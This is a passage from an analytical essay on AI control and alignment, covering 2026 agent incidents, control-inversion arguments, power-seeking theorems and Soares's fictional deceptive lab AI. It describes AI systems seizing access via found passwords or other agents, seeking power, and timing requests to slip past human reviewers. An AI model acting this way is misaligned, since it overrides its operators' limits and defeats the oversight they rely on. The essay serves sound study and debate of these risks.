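In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that keeping AI under control "does not require drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". Critics disagreed, and the forum post *AI is not normal technology*, for example, calls their view of AI deeply wrong, although its author suspects some of their policy conclusions are right.

Narayanan and Kapoor took a more cautious position in a September 2026 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, written after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and other incidents had come to light. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, the incidents revived an old disagreement between researchers who emphasise alignment and those who emphasise external control. Narayanan and Kapoor see something to learn from both groups. They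 agree with security practitioners that OpenAI took inadequate precautions, and they say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But they reject the view that companies only need to apply 30-year-old security methods. They write that control of AI agents "is not a solved problem" and will keep pace with more capable agents only if people invest enough in it.

They want investment in researching better methods, turning existing research into usable tools, and changing organisations so that their staff use those tools. They also want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They describe themselves as cautiously optimistic that control can keep up.

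Narayanan and Kapoor still think that extra money spent on control is likely to do more good than extra money spent on alignment, which they call helpful but not sufficient. They reason that alignment has received most of the attention and investment so far, while companies have left known controls unused. This is plausible, since adopting a known control is probably easier than making every model trustworthy. But the ranking may change once those controls are in place, and those who put alignment first are mostly worried about what happens then. Narayanan and Kapoor add that neither alignment nor control does much about people who deliberately use AI to attack others.

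The essay also lists mistakes, two of which concern the first premise of the staged-trust argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, before wide deployment, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. A laboratory has to run a system to find out what it can do, so it can't wait for the system to prove itself first. If a test gives an agent powerful tools and is poorly contained, the agent may reach consequential systems before anyone has decided to trust it. A company can fix this by treating its own tests as the first stage of deployment and controlling them strictly. But such caution was supposed to be part of how organisations adopt technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor now want law and outside pressure to ensure it.

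### Will dangerous behaviour show itself in time?

Narayanan and Kapoor believe the incidents also support their continuity hypothesis, which is that dangerous behaviour will become visible before AI systems can do serious harm, giving people time to respond. They argue that in 2026 the behaviour of "rogue" agents became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. The public reacted fiercely to fairly small harms.

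The hypothesis could save the staged-trust argument even if deception eventually works. A system needs several skills to hide its intentions through every trial and then do great damage, and it is unlikely to acquire them all at once. If these skills develop gradually, some systems will try to deceive people and fail before any system succeeds. Developers would learn from the failed attempts and improve their controls. The assumption that a system attempts a takeover only when it has a good chance of success suggests there would be fewer failures to learn from, but real systems may misjudge their chances.

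For warnings to be useful, people have to respond to them before the next, more capable systems arrive. Neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor the AI Futures Project expects a sudden jump in capability. But the AI Futures Project notes that an exponential curve is perfectly continuous, and so is the face of Mount Everest, "but you still wouldn't want to ski down it." The two camps can therefore agree that capability grows continuously and still disagree about how much time a warning provides. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, because they had underplayed how unevenly its abilities develop. If the skill that matters most for escaping controls can improve much faster than the others, the period between the first warning and serious harm may be short.

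Controls also depend on people interpreting warning signs correctly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels for policymakers. At level 0, nobody has observed any indicator of lost control. At level 1, indicators appear only in research or controlled evaluations. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Such a scale is most useful if danger increases one level at a time. But the institute's paper also describes systems that conceal their reasoning or change their behaviour to evade evaluation, and a system that did either well could keep the warning level too low. If developers responded to each incident by removing only the behaviour they had noticed, fewer warnings might mean either that the systems were safer or that the remaining problems were harder to detect.

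Narayanan and Kapoor call it an open question whether public anger will lead companies to change, and they describe this as a test of their framework. The incidents so far give more support to the first half of the hypothesis, that people would notice misbehaviour early, than to the second half, that they would use the time well.

### An adversary like an intelligence service

The AI Futures Project regards control as an important part of any safety plan, but mainly for the early stage, when AI systems are close to human level. At that stage, even a mediocre control system can provide time to develop something better, as it does in the group's future scenario. The group grants that such controls might work indefinitely if AI remained unimpressive and did little on its own initiative, but it doubts that this will happen.

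Once it doesn't, the AI Futures Project argues, ordinary computer security is the wrong model. The group borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all threats into Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence service) and not-Mossad. A good password and some care with emails will probably protect you from not-Mossad, but nothing will protect you from Mossad. The group compares Narayanan and Kapoor's plan to relying on encrypted web connections, and its own to making sure that Mossad never wants to kill you.

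Ordinary computer security relies on three assumptions. A company can be certain that some of its tools, such as its spam filter, are not working against it. Its attackers spend less on attacking it than a state would. And even if hackers often escape punishment, they can't overthrow the legal order that protects the company's rights. The AI Futures Project expects a hostile superintelligence to break all three assumptions. Intelligence agencies already work without the first. The CIA presumably has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies, so it makes staff loyalty, the human equivalent of AI alignment, central to its work.

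The comparison is an objection to the second premise of the staged-trust argument, because a good spy behaves perfectly until it matters, and to the fourth, because an adversary with a state's abilities can get past the controls during the trial.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that Mossad is dangerous partly because a government gives it money, trained staff and legal protection. These are forms of power, and most of them are granted. An AI agent with the skill of an entire intelligence service but credentials for only 10 machines would start with none of them. The analogy therefore assumes much of what it needs to show, which is that enough skill will turn into the resources of a state. The reply is weaker inside an AI laboratory, where agents start with access to far more than 10 machines.

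Intelligence agencies vet employees for loyalty, but they also limit what each employee may see because vetting can fail. This is the principle of least privilege. The analogy supports using control and alignment together more than relying on alignment alone. The AI Futures Project's preferred plan also requires someone to know how to align a superintelligent system and check that they have succeeded.

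Defenders will have AI as well, which is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism. But the first of the three assumptions matters here, because a company that asks one copy of a model to watch another may not know whether it can trust the watcher. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest having simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones. Such watchers are easier to trust but less capable than the systems they watch. Neither group has answered what is probably the most important technical question between them, which is how much less capable a watcher can be and still oversee the other system effectively.

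### Control inversion

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, goes further than the AI Futures Project. In *Control Inversion*, he argues that superintelligent AI would be fundamentally uncontrollable even if it were perfectly aligned. Tools give power to their users, but he expects AI to increasingly absorb power instead as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous. He concludes that the winner of a race to superintelligence would not keep control of it for long, if at all.

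He sets a demanding standard for meaningful control, which requires that people can understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Narayanan and Kapoor's controls mostly concern the last three. But people also need to understand a good deal about what a system is doing to audit it or to know when to override it, though Narayanan and Kapoor could object that a bank doesn't need to understand a burglar to keep him out of the vault.

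Aguirre's first argument is that control is adversarial. It places people in conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and he thinks they would lose that conflict regardless of the restrictions they started with. This argument is against the fourth premise, much like the comparison with Mossad, and the same replies are available.

The second argument applies even when no one is hostile. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose fast-growing company runs fifty times faster than she does, so it goes through nearly a year while she works for a week. Her employees mean well, but they can't wait months for every answer, so they find ways to proceed without her. Anthropic's Jack Clark calls the analogy "quite persuasive" in his newsletter Import AI and describes how such a company would gradually take over the executive's decisions. She would keep her title and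 perhaps a veto, but she would rarely know which decisions to block.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre writes that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people, so a factor of 50 is not extreme by his standards. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer makes a related argument that doesn't depend on speed. He argues that a superintelligent AI would be hard to instruct sensibly, whether or not it wanted to follow the instructions.

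The example of the slow executive challenges the third premise, because people can't stop or repair what they haven't had time to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by arguing that few real tasks require superhuman speed. Where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automated tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. A circuit breaker, for example, can act before the executive notices a problem. She could also require her signature for certain actions, such as large payments. This would protect her against the worst surprises, but the company would often have to wait for her, and a rival with a less cautious executive would overtake it.

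Aguirre's third argument is that races between companies, and economic pressure to delegate to AI, discourage strict controls. If he is right, the first premise fails because companies trust a system before it has proved reliable, and the third fails because they keep using a system that has misbehaved. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that races to the bottom in safety have been common in industry, but reply that regulation ended many of them by making companies bear the cost of their own accidents. They also expect poorly controlled AI to be too unreliable to make business sense. The argument therefore depends largely on whether governments act in time. Aguirre has another reason to doubt that they will, because he thinks the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would be much faster than people commonly assume. That would also undermine the continuity hypothesis, by leaving little time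 between a warning and the danger.

Aguirre's second and third arguments, unlike his first, are largely about granted access. The employees in his analogy take over decisions that the executive is too slow to make, and she gives up many of them because the business depends on it. A company could prevent all seized access and still lose control this way, so a defence built on passwords and sandboxes is poorly suited to the problem.

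Aguirre sees one technical route by which people might in theory control a superintelligence, which is to build it from formally verified systems, meaning programs mathematically proved to have certain properties. They would have to develop it with extreme care and expand its abilities gradually, which he says would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. Elsewhere he says that a guarantee should consist of a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number, as in other safety-critical fields. Engineers can already prove simple properties of quite short programs, and he hopes AI will help them do the same for much more complex ones, including the software that surrounds a model. Narayanan and Kapoor also list formal verification among their controls, so the two sides disagree less about what good control would look like than about how much of it is needed before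 anyone builds more capable systems.

Aguirre's first argument and the comparison with Mossad both assume that a highly capable system would work against the people who restrict it. Even weak controls will hold if no system tries to get past them. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They can therefore concede a lot about how well a superhuman adversary would do against their controls and still doubt that capable AI will be an adversary.

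## Why solving hard problems might lead to seeking power

Yudkowsky and Soares expect conflict between a capable AI system and its operators to come from the work the system does, not from hatred. To solve a hard and unfamiliar problem, they argue, the system has to search for actions that lead to a particular outcome. Whatever that outcome is, the search will tend to favour actions that bring in resources, keep options open and keep the system running. When people block one of these actions, the system searches for the next best one. The restrictions that developers train into a model therefore become less effective as the model gets better at searching.

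The conclusion needs all of these steps, and some have much better support than others.

### Choosing actions for their results

A chess program is a narrow consequentialist because it chooses moves for their predicted results, but only on the board. People plan like this across many activities, and Arbital gives the example of a chess player who needs milk. A good move wins a game, which wins a tournament, which brings prize money, which pays for a rental car, which gets the player to the supermarket. A system that could plan across domains like this would choose actions for their effects on the real world.

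Some systems get good results without predicting the effects of their actions. A program that has learned the video game Pong may just repeat the movements that won before. Natural selection produced spider webs without predicting that they would catch flies. Arbital calls such systems pseudoconsequentialist. They differ from systems that predict outcomes in how they respond when circumstances change. For example, natural selection favoured human genes that led to reproduction, but it didn't immediately adapt when people began to use birth control. A system that only repeats what worked is less worrying because it can't find a way to gain power that its training never rewarded.

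Arbital also argues that a system's habits matter less as its skill grows. An observer might describe a weak chess program by its habit of advancing its pawns. A program far better than any human drops a habit whenever following it would lose the game, so the observer can't guess the next move but can confidently predict a win. One reader of the entry asked whether two superhuman programs might still have recognisable styles, one attacking and the other defensive. There are often several ways to win, and if a very strong system can have a style, that style might include asking for permission.

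### Do hard problems need a search?

In the 2021 conversations, Ngo suggested that a mind could be built around something like obedience as naturally as around a goal. Yudkowsky replied that reality is complicated, so even a simple outcome can require complicated behaviour. A rulebook that reliably produced the outcome would need a rule for every circumstance. For example, a rulebook for hunters would need a rule for flooded rivers, whereas a hunter who wants food can work out how to deal with one. For a new problem, nobody knows the circumstances well enough to write the rules, and there are no past solutions to copy.

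Yudkowsky thought science clearly shows that solving hard problems involves searching for actions with particular consequences. A scientist has to invent hypotheses about the world and then design an experiment whose result would depend on which hypothesis is true, and designing the experiment is already a search of this kind.

Ngo then asked about a system that only writes plans for people to carry out. Yudkowsky answered that the danger comes from the work and hardly depends on who does the last part. A plan is a route to an outcome, and a person who follows it without understanding it adds little protection. He granted that a planner built to consider only hypothetical situations would be somewhat safer. But its operators could describe the real world to it as a hypothetical, and it would then plan for the real world without any change to its internals.

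Arbital raises similar doubts about two other proposals. An "oracle" only answers questions, but many of the suggested uses for oracles involve asking them for plans. A system that imitates a person will have to represent that person's planning internally. Removing the planning from either system may also remove much of its usefulness.

Ngo's most persuasive replies were about degree. A system might understand only roughly how to affect the world, or lose track of its aims after a few days because its training never rewarded a longer memory. It might spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on influencing the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought that even 1% would be lethal if the system could design microscopic machines and the 1% let it complete a thought about how to kill its operators. He compared the problem to building an AI driver for red cars. One could in principle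 build a driver that can't drive blue cars, but the first one training produces will probably be able to drive both.

Yudkowsky also conceded that machines already outperformed people at many tasks without being able to search widely enough even to attempt a takeover. He said he could not have foreseen that a system so far below human generality would predict the shapes of proteins by 2021, as AlphaFold 2 did. A problem can therefore be hard for people without needing a wide search, which limits his claim. The claim is most convincing for problems that cross many domains, have few solved examples to learn from and require the system to test ideas in the world.

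### What almost any goal needs

Besides survival, Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals includes keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. A system doesn't have to value any of these for its own sake. Even one that places no value on survival has a reason to stay running if its goal lies in the future. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead" (quoted in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, 2022).

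Even a modest goal can give an agent reason to seek many resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is less useful than the one before, but the agent has a reason to continue as long as it loses nothing that matters to it by checking and no other action is better.

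Whether an agent keeps checking depends on how much it values the resources it would use. Suppose the first check raises its confidence by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If the agent values the resources for each check as much as 0.05 points of confidence, it stops after two. Only an agent that gives almost no weight to resources would go on to fill a planet with inspection equipment.

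Bostrom makes other qualifications that summaries often omit. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any single copy. An agent with reliable expert advice may gain little from knowing more itself. He mentions the sea squirt, which swims as a larva until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and, having less need for its brain, digests part of it. Agents that can't gather resources easily may not find them worth the effort, and competition from equally powerful agents further complicates predictions of what an agent will seek. His most dramatic conclusions concern a superintelligence with advanced technology and no serious rivals.

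### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this reasoning in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a finite set of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. A reward that arrives one step later is worth γ (gamma) times as much, where γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1.

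Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they imagine drawing a reward function at random and working out how well the agent could do from a given state if it acted optimally. They then average over all the reward functions that might have been drawn:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the largest total reward the agent can expect from state s, with later rewards discounted. R(s) is the reward for state s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and can't change that reward. The fraction at the front converts the total into an amount per step.

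As a small example, suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to a single end state, where the agent will stay for good. The right branch leads to a junction, where it can choose among three end states. The reward for each state is drawn independently from the numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely.

At the left end state, the agent has no further choices and receives 0.5 per step on average, so POWER is 0.5. At the junction, it can pick the best of three draws, which averages 0.75, so POWER there is 0.75.

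An optimal agent that cares only about where it ends up goes right whenever the best of the four end states is one of the three on that side. Each end state is equally likely to be the best, so this happens for three quarters of reward functions. Most of the places the agent might want to reach are on the right, so it doesn't need to value freedom or power to go that way.

The result holds even if the rewards aren't uniform. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and the highest number falls on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that when one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The proof requires that neither set overlaps with the remaining outcomes.

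Shutdown resembles the left branch, since a switched-off agent has one end state and no way out of it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but replacing the usual scoring with other reward functions. For most of these, a player that maximizes long-run average reward avoids being eaten by the ghosts, because it would then lose access to thousands of other outcomes.

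In the fork example, the share of reward functions that favour going right depends heavily on the agent's patience (γ) and equals 1/2 + γ/4. An agent that looks only one step ahead (γ = 0) is equally likely to prefer either branch. At γ = 0.5 the share is 62.5%, and it approaches 75% only as γ approaches 1.

A loss of reward can outweigh the benefit of having more options. If the patient agent has to give up 0.3 reward per step to use the right branch, that branch is optimal for only about 45% of reward functions, even though the junction still offers more options. Each extra option also adds less than the one before. A fourth end state on the right would raise the average best reward from 0.75 to 0.8, while a hundredth would add about 0.0001.

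More POWER doesn't always make an action more likely to be optimal, even when there is no penalty for gaining it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Turner, describes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with POWER of 2/3. The action that leads to less POWER is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. This is possible because POWER is an average, so large gains under a minority of reward functions can raise it.

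Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Most real tasks are only partly observable, and even a superhuman trained system is rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to hold in these cases too but don't prove it. Their definition of "most" also gives every rearrangement of a reward function equal weight, but developers don't choose among rearrangements at random. Turner and colleagues respond that developers may still find it hard to specify a reward that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

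The theorem also doesn't cover effects on other people. An agent that goes right at the fork takes nothing from anyone, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents. Their result supports the already plausible claim that options are useful for most goals, but it is only weak evidence about whether a trained model will take access that its operators have refused.

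### When people close one route

Arbital describes the nearest unblocked strategy in a sentence: once people block one road to an outcome, the next-best road is often a very similar one that they didn't block. The company with 1,000 machines can show why. Suppose a service has failed because of a fault on a machine outside the agent's reach. The agent has found four ways to get the service running again:

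| Route | Predicted chance of restoring the service |
|---|---|
| Use a password from a log file | 95% |
| Use a copy of the same password from a backup | 94% |
| Ask another agent that has access to make the change | 85% |
| Report the fault and wait for an engineer | 60% |

The company wants the agent to report the fault. If the company trains it not to take passwords from log files, an agent that looks only at the chance of success will use the backup. If the company trains it not to use any password it comes across, it will turn to the other agent. To get the report this way, the company has to block every route with more than a 60% chance of success. A more skilled successor will probably find routes that aren't in the table. The old prohibitions will still work on the routes they cover, but those routes will be a smaller share of what the agent could do.

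It would be better to use a broad control outside the model or to change how the agent ranks its options. If the company changes the password, it closes the first two routes, however the agent found the password. If the agent ranks any unapproved access as worse than a long outage, reporting becomes the best route in the table and also beats unapproved routes that nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers know how to instil such a preference reliably, but that doubt doesn't follow from the nearest-unblocked argument alone.

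Penalising a model whenever someone notices it seeking power can make the problem worse. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, seeking power often leads to results that training rewards, so these penalties could teach the model to seek power discreetly. In the example, training would favour the route that left the fewest traces.

### Deception without a deceptive thought

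*Deep Deceptiveness* gives the most detailed account of how a trained restriction could fail. Soares wrote it in response to researchers who suggested simply training AI systems not to deceive. His central example is a fictional AI system that designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it against deception so thoroughly that an internal mechanism cuts off any reasoning that looks like the beginning of a deceptive plan.

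The system prepares an unusually long batch of instructions and checks the plan for flaws. It finds that long batches have led to long delays, and that the delays grow faster than the batches do. Extrapolating from this pattern, it estimates a more than 1% chance that the new batch will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

The delays actually occur because people are reading the instructions and deciding whether to reject them, but the system can't work this out. Its developers left rejected batches out of its memory so that it wouldn't learn to resist interruption, and the internal mechanism blocks any reasoning about human review because it might lead to deception. The system can still treat a delay as an obstacle, since one that ignored obstacles would be useless for research.

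It looks for patterns and finds that delays also depend on how novel the instructions are and what kinds of questions the operators ask that day. The mechanism then starts to cut off its reasoning. A separate monitoring process registers the interruptions as a malfunction and applies a general technique that has solved other problems, translating the situation into an abstract form and solving it there. The result is a network of points and weighted links. Some points represent operators, and the weights represent how carefully each one tends to check.

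By searching this network, the system finds that it can get its instructions past the reviewers if it sends about a dozen small requests first, then submits the long batch on a particular weekday. The mechanism against deception isn't triggered because it has never operated on abstract networks, and extending it to them might damage the system's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic.

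No single step in the story is deceptive. Developers want a capable system to check plans, investigate delays and restate problems. Soares argues that the advantage of deceiving the operators is a fact about the system's situation, and that the system will have more ways to exploit this fact as it gets better at finding useful ones. Developers can train it to avoid the obvious forms of deception with little loss of ability, but training it to stop combining useful techniques in new ways would cripple it. For the same reason, he thinks a good record from an immature system is poor evidence of how its more capable successors will behave.

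He sees at least two ways to solve the problem. Developers could build a system whose goals really wouldn't benefit from deception, so that it could consider the question freely and conclude it shouldn't deceive anyone. Or they could make sure a system never combines its techniques in a deceptive way. He thinks this is possible in principle but would take a much deeper understanding of the system's reasoning than other people seem to expect.

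Soares calls his story fanciful and says that real systems will fail in other ways. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, commented on a draft that people who want honest AI mostly plan to train systems to report their internal reasoning faithfully, which is different from punishing deception. Soares replied that he had met researchers at major laboratories who seemed to think punishment might be enough, and that shallow training in honest reporting would fail in a similar way. Xu also wondered why a system would get around the restriction through an abstract network when something far more mundane might work, and Soares agreed that this was a fair question.

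The story also depends on the system never asking the laboratory why it is slow. A model that had learned to raise unexplained problems with its operators would have quickly learned the reason. The laboratory also made the trick possible by checking less carefully on some days. If it had reviewed every batch to the same standard, the system would have gained nothing by waiting for a particular weekday. Soares makes a plausible case that a ban on specific kinds of reasoning will let some of that reasoning through, but his case against controls that apply regardless of what the system was thinking is weaker.

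### An incentive is not yet a prediction

Much of the philosophical criticism concerns Bostrom's inference that many intelligent agents will probably pursue resources because resources would help with most goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something may be useful to have even when it isn't worth trying to get. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and he might fail. Likewise, if an AI system's only goal were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for the system to stop and acquire advanced technology, because that would delay the milk.

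Gallow tests the inference with decision theory. He supposes that nobody knows what a superintelligent agent wants, and represents its desires by a function that assigns a number to every way the world could turn out. He picks this function at random, gives the agent several acts to choose from, and asks whether any act has more than an equal share of the probability. With four acts, an equal share is 25%, so an act that the agent takes 30% of the time would count as favoured, although the agent would usually do something else.

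Even by this lenient test, Gallow finds only three biases. The agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve its present desires, and that give it more options later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or acquiring resources. This makes the default outcome look much less grim than Bostrom suggests, though Gallow accepts that these three biases may be a reason to worry.

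The bias towards later choices agrees with the theorem of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow warns against calling it a bias towards power in the ordinary sense. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without any drawback, it is trivially useful, as free birthday candles are. If it means having more options, it may not be useful at all, because more options take longer to consider and can provoke resentment in others. In a reply to readers online, Gallow added that two of his biases work against each other. More plans are possible after an early move that opens up options, which favours making that move, but those plans also leave more to chance, which counts against it. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the case they were discussing.

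Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence could acquire resources so easily that it would take them anyway. He replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't call the drawbacks small without assuming something about the agent's desires. He is right about drawbacks such as guilt or a dislike of disorder. But time and the risk of failure are drawbacks for almost any goal, and they tend to shrink as skill rises. An agent that needs a month to break into a machine has a good reason to wait for the engineer, but it may lose that reason once it can break in within a second. Greater capability could therefore turn a weak incentive into a decisive one even if the agent's goals stayed the same.

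Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds a wider gap in Bostrom's inference by separating three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the last supports a forecast of catastrophe. Thorstad says money would help with many of his own goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor theorems like that of Turner and colleagues establish the third claim.

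Thorstad supports this with a small test of a language model. Russell had imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to run medical trials. Thorstad gave the same goal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. It proposed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would infect people with tumours, it refused and gave moral reasons. This counts against the old idea that a machine would follow instructions with idiotic literalness. It is much weaker evidence of how a model would act, because its answer to a question about tumours doesn't show what it would do as an agent that could take a shortcut on a hard task.

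*The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on instrumental convergence to discuss people's ability to override AI systems, concedes in response to Gallow that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction." The same conclusion follows from the fork example, where a penalty of 0.3 was enough to make the branch with more options the worse choice under most reward functions.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because one often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, control of a company's payroll may be worth more than control of its laboratory to one agent and less to another. He concludes that the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute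 or nearly absolute power. An agent that controlled everything would have both the payroll and the laboratory, so the comparison would no longer depend on its goal. On this view, the claim is little help in predicting what today's systems will do. It would be more help with systems strong enough to take over, if greater skill can ever make a system that strong.

### Does competence require a single goal?

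The argument also assumes that a highly capable system behaves as though it had consistent aims. A model made up of thousands of separate habits might seek resources in one conversation and not in the next. Yudkowsky expects consistency because inconsistency is wasteful. Suppose an agent trades five apples for something on Monday, exchanges it for two oranges on Tuesday and then exchanges the oranges for four apples. It has lost an apple and gained nothing. Training that penalises such losses will push the parts of a system to work together. Yudkowsky believes that the result will increasingly resemble an agent that maximises a utility function, which is a single score for how good each outcome is.

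Several mathematical results, known as coherence theorems, are supposed to support this. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that the theorems people usually cite don't show that an agent must either maximise a utility function or follow a strategy that leaves it worse off than it needed to be. One of their assumptions is completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

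People often have incomplete preferences. Someone may have no preference between a teaching job and a nursing job, and still have none after the school offers another £100 a year. She isn't indifferent, because then the extra money would have made her prefer teaching. But she could give up the better-paid teaching job for the nursing job, and later give up the nursing job for the original teaching job, which would leave her £100 a year worse off. Thornley points out that she can avoid this loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down, and that her choices still won't be explained by any utility function.

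This matters for safety because an agent might have no preference between being shut down early and being shut down late, and so wouldn't give anything up to influence the timing. Thornley has proposed training agents to have preference gaps of this kind. A defender of the coherence argument could answer that each choice the agent makes under its rule restricts its later choices a little more, so after many choices it might act much like an agent with complete preferences.

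Yudkowsky answers that such objections take the theorems too literally. He told Ngo that no person or animal maximises utility exactly, but that their behaviour succeeds to the extent that it approximates doing so. That may be true, but the argument then loses the certainty of a proof, and how closely a capable system has to approximate pursuing a single goal becomes an empirical question about real systems and their training. Bostrom makes the related point that an agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but an agent that never meets such a bookmaker has little reason to remove every inconsistency.

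Other philosophers question other parts of the argument. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals, though Bostrom and Gallow both expect agents to do so. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the case for dangerous convergence needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and questions whether existing accounts can support it. These criticisms show that one can't derive the danger from the concept of rationality alone, though they don't show that capable systems will be safe.

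### Short errands and long projects

The argument changes for a bounded task, one with a clear end and a modest result, but some of its steps still hold. An agent that has ten minutes to restart a service still chooses actions for their results, and if the company blocks one shortcut, it may well use another. Neither behavior requires a goal that lasts beyond the task. The system in Soares's story was only trying to get one batch of experiments through a laboratory. A company could therefore see agents seize access even if they have no long-term ambitions.

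The drive to gather resources and avoid shutdown is much weaker in bounded tasks. An agent with ten minutes to finish a task has some reason to keep running for those ten minutes and to get whatever would help within that time. It has no reason to care whether the company replaces it next year, or to seek resources that would arrive after the deadline.

Now suppose the company tells an agent to keep the service running for ten years. In that time, it can expect expired passwords, budget cuts, new managers and a plan to replace it with a newer model. Any of these could stop the service, so an agent that cares only about keeping it running has a reason to obtain spare machines, money and allies. An agent would go from finding shortcuts to seeking lasting power only if its goal reached far into the future, or if resources were so easy to get that even a short task justified taking a lot of them.

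A deadline in the instructions doesn't guarantee a bounded goal. Bostrom's agent had a task that sounded finite, but its goal included no condition for when to stop checking the paperclips. The limit has to be part of the system's goal, for example as a penalty for time and effort or a standard of "good enough".

People can also decide how long the tasks are, which gives the deployment control account a useful measure. A company could divide the ten-year job into daily tasks and have an engineer review the results in between. Yudkowsky regards a similar precaution, strictly limiting how much a system can consider at once, as one of several that reduce the danger without removing it. But frequent reviews slow the work down, and some projects may be hard to divide. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that curing ageing would take a dogged, strategic system, then short tasks are least adequate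 for the work that people most want done.

None of this shows whether the models companies train pursue outcomes in the way the argument requires. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that they do, because of how training works.

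## Whether training produces models that pursue outcomes

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei restates the case for power-seeking in terms of training. In this argument, developers train a model on a wide variety of tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. Power helps with all of them, so the model learns either to value power for its own sake or to reason about every task in a way that leads to seeking power. After release, it treats the real world as another task and seeks power there too.

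Amodei thinks this story presents a vague argument about incentives as a proof. He objects most to its hidden assumption that a model has one narrow goal and plans cleanly towards it. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much messier than this. In pre-training, a model learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing and picks up a range of humanlike motivations, or "personas". He describes post-training, which later turns the model into an assistant, as mostly selecting from these personas rather than installing a new goal. Post-training can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so that it doesn't have to derive its methods from the goal alone.

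He rejects the idea that a model trained to follow instructions is as harmless as a robot vacuum cleaner, because researchers have already seen models deceive people, attempt blackmail and cheat by hacking their software environments. He worries about a "more moderate" version of the pessimistic view, in which training produces many strange behaviours, some of which will be focused and persistent, and some of those will be destructive. A model might pick up the idea of rebellion from science fiction, or take a moral principle to the extreme of killing people. It might also seek power because it has a power-hungry personality, without having reasoned that power would help it achieve a goal.

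Amodei runs a company that sells these models, and much of his evidence comes from its own staff. But he makes his case harder by granting that models become more coherent over long periods as they become more capable, because long tasks require it. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree, but Amodei denies that a model able to stick to a task for weeks must also come to treat power as a means to completing it.

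### Shaped cognition

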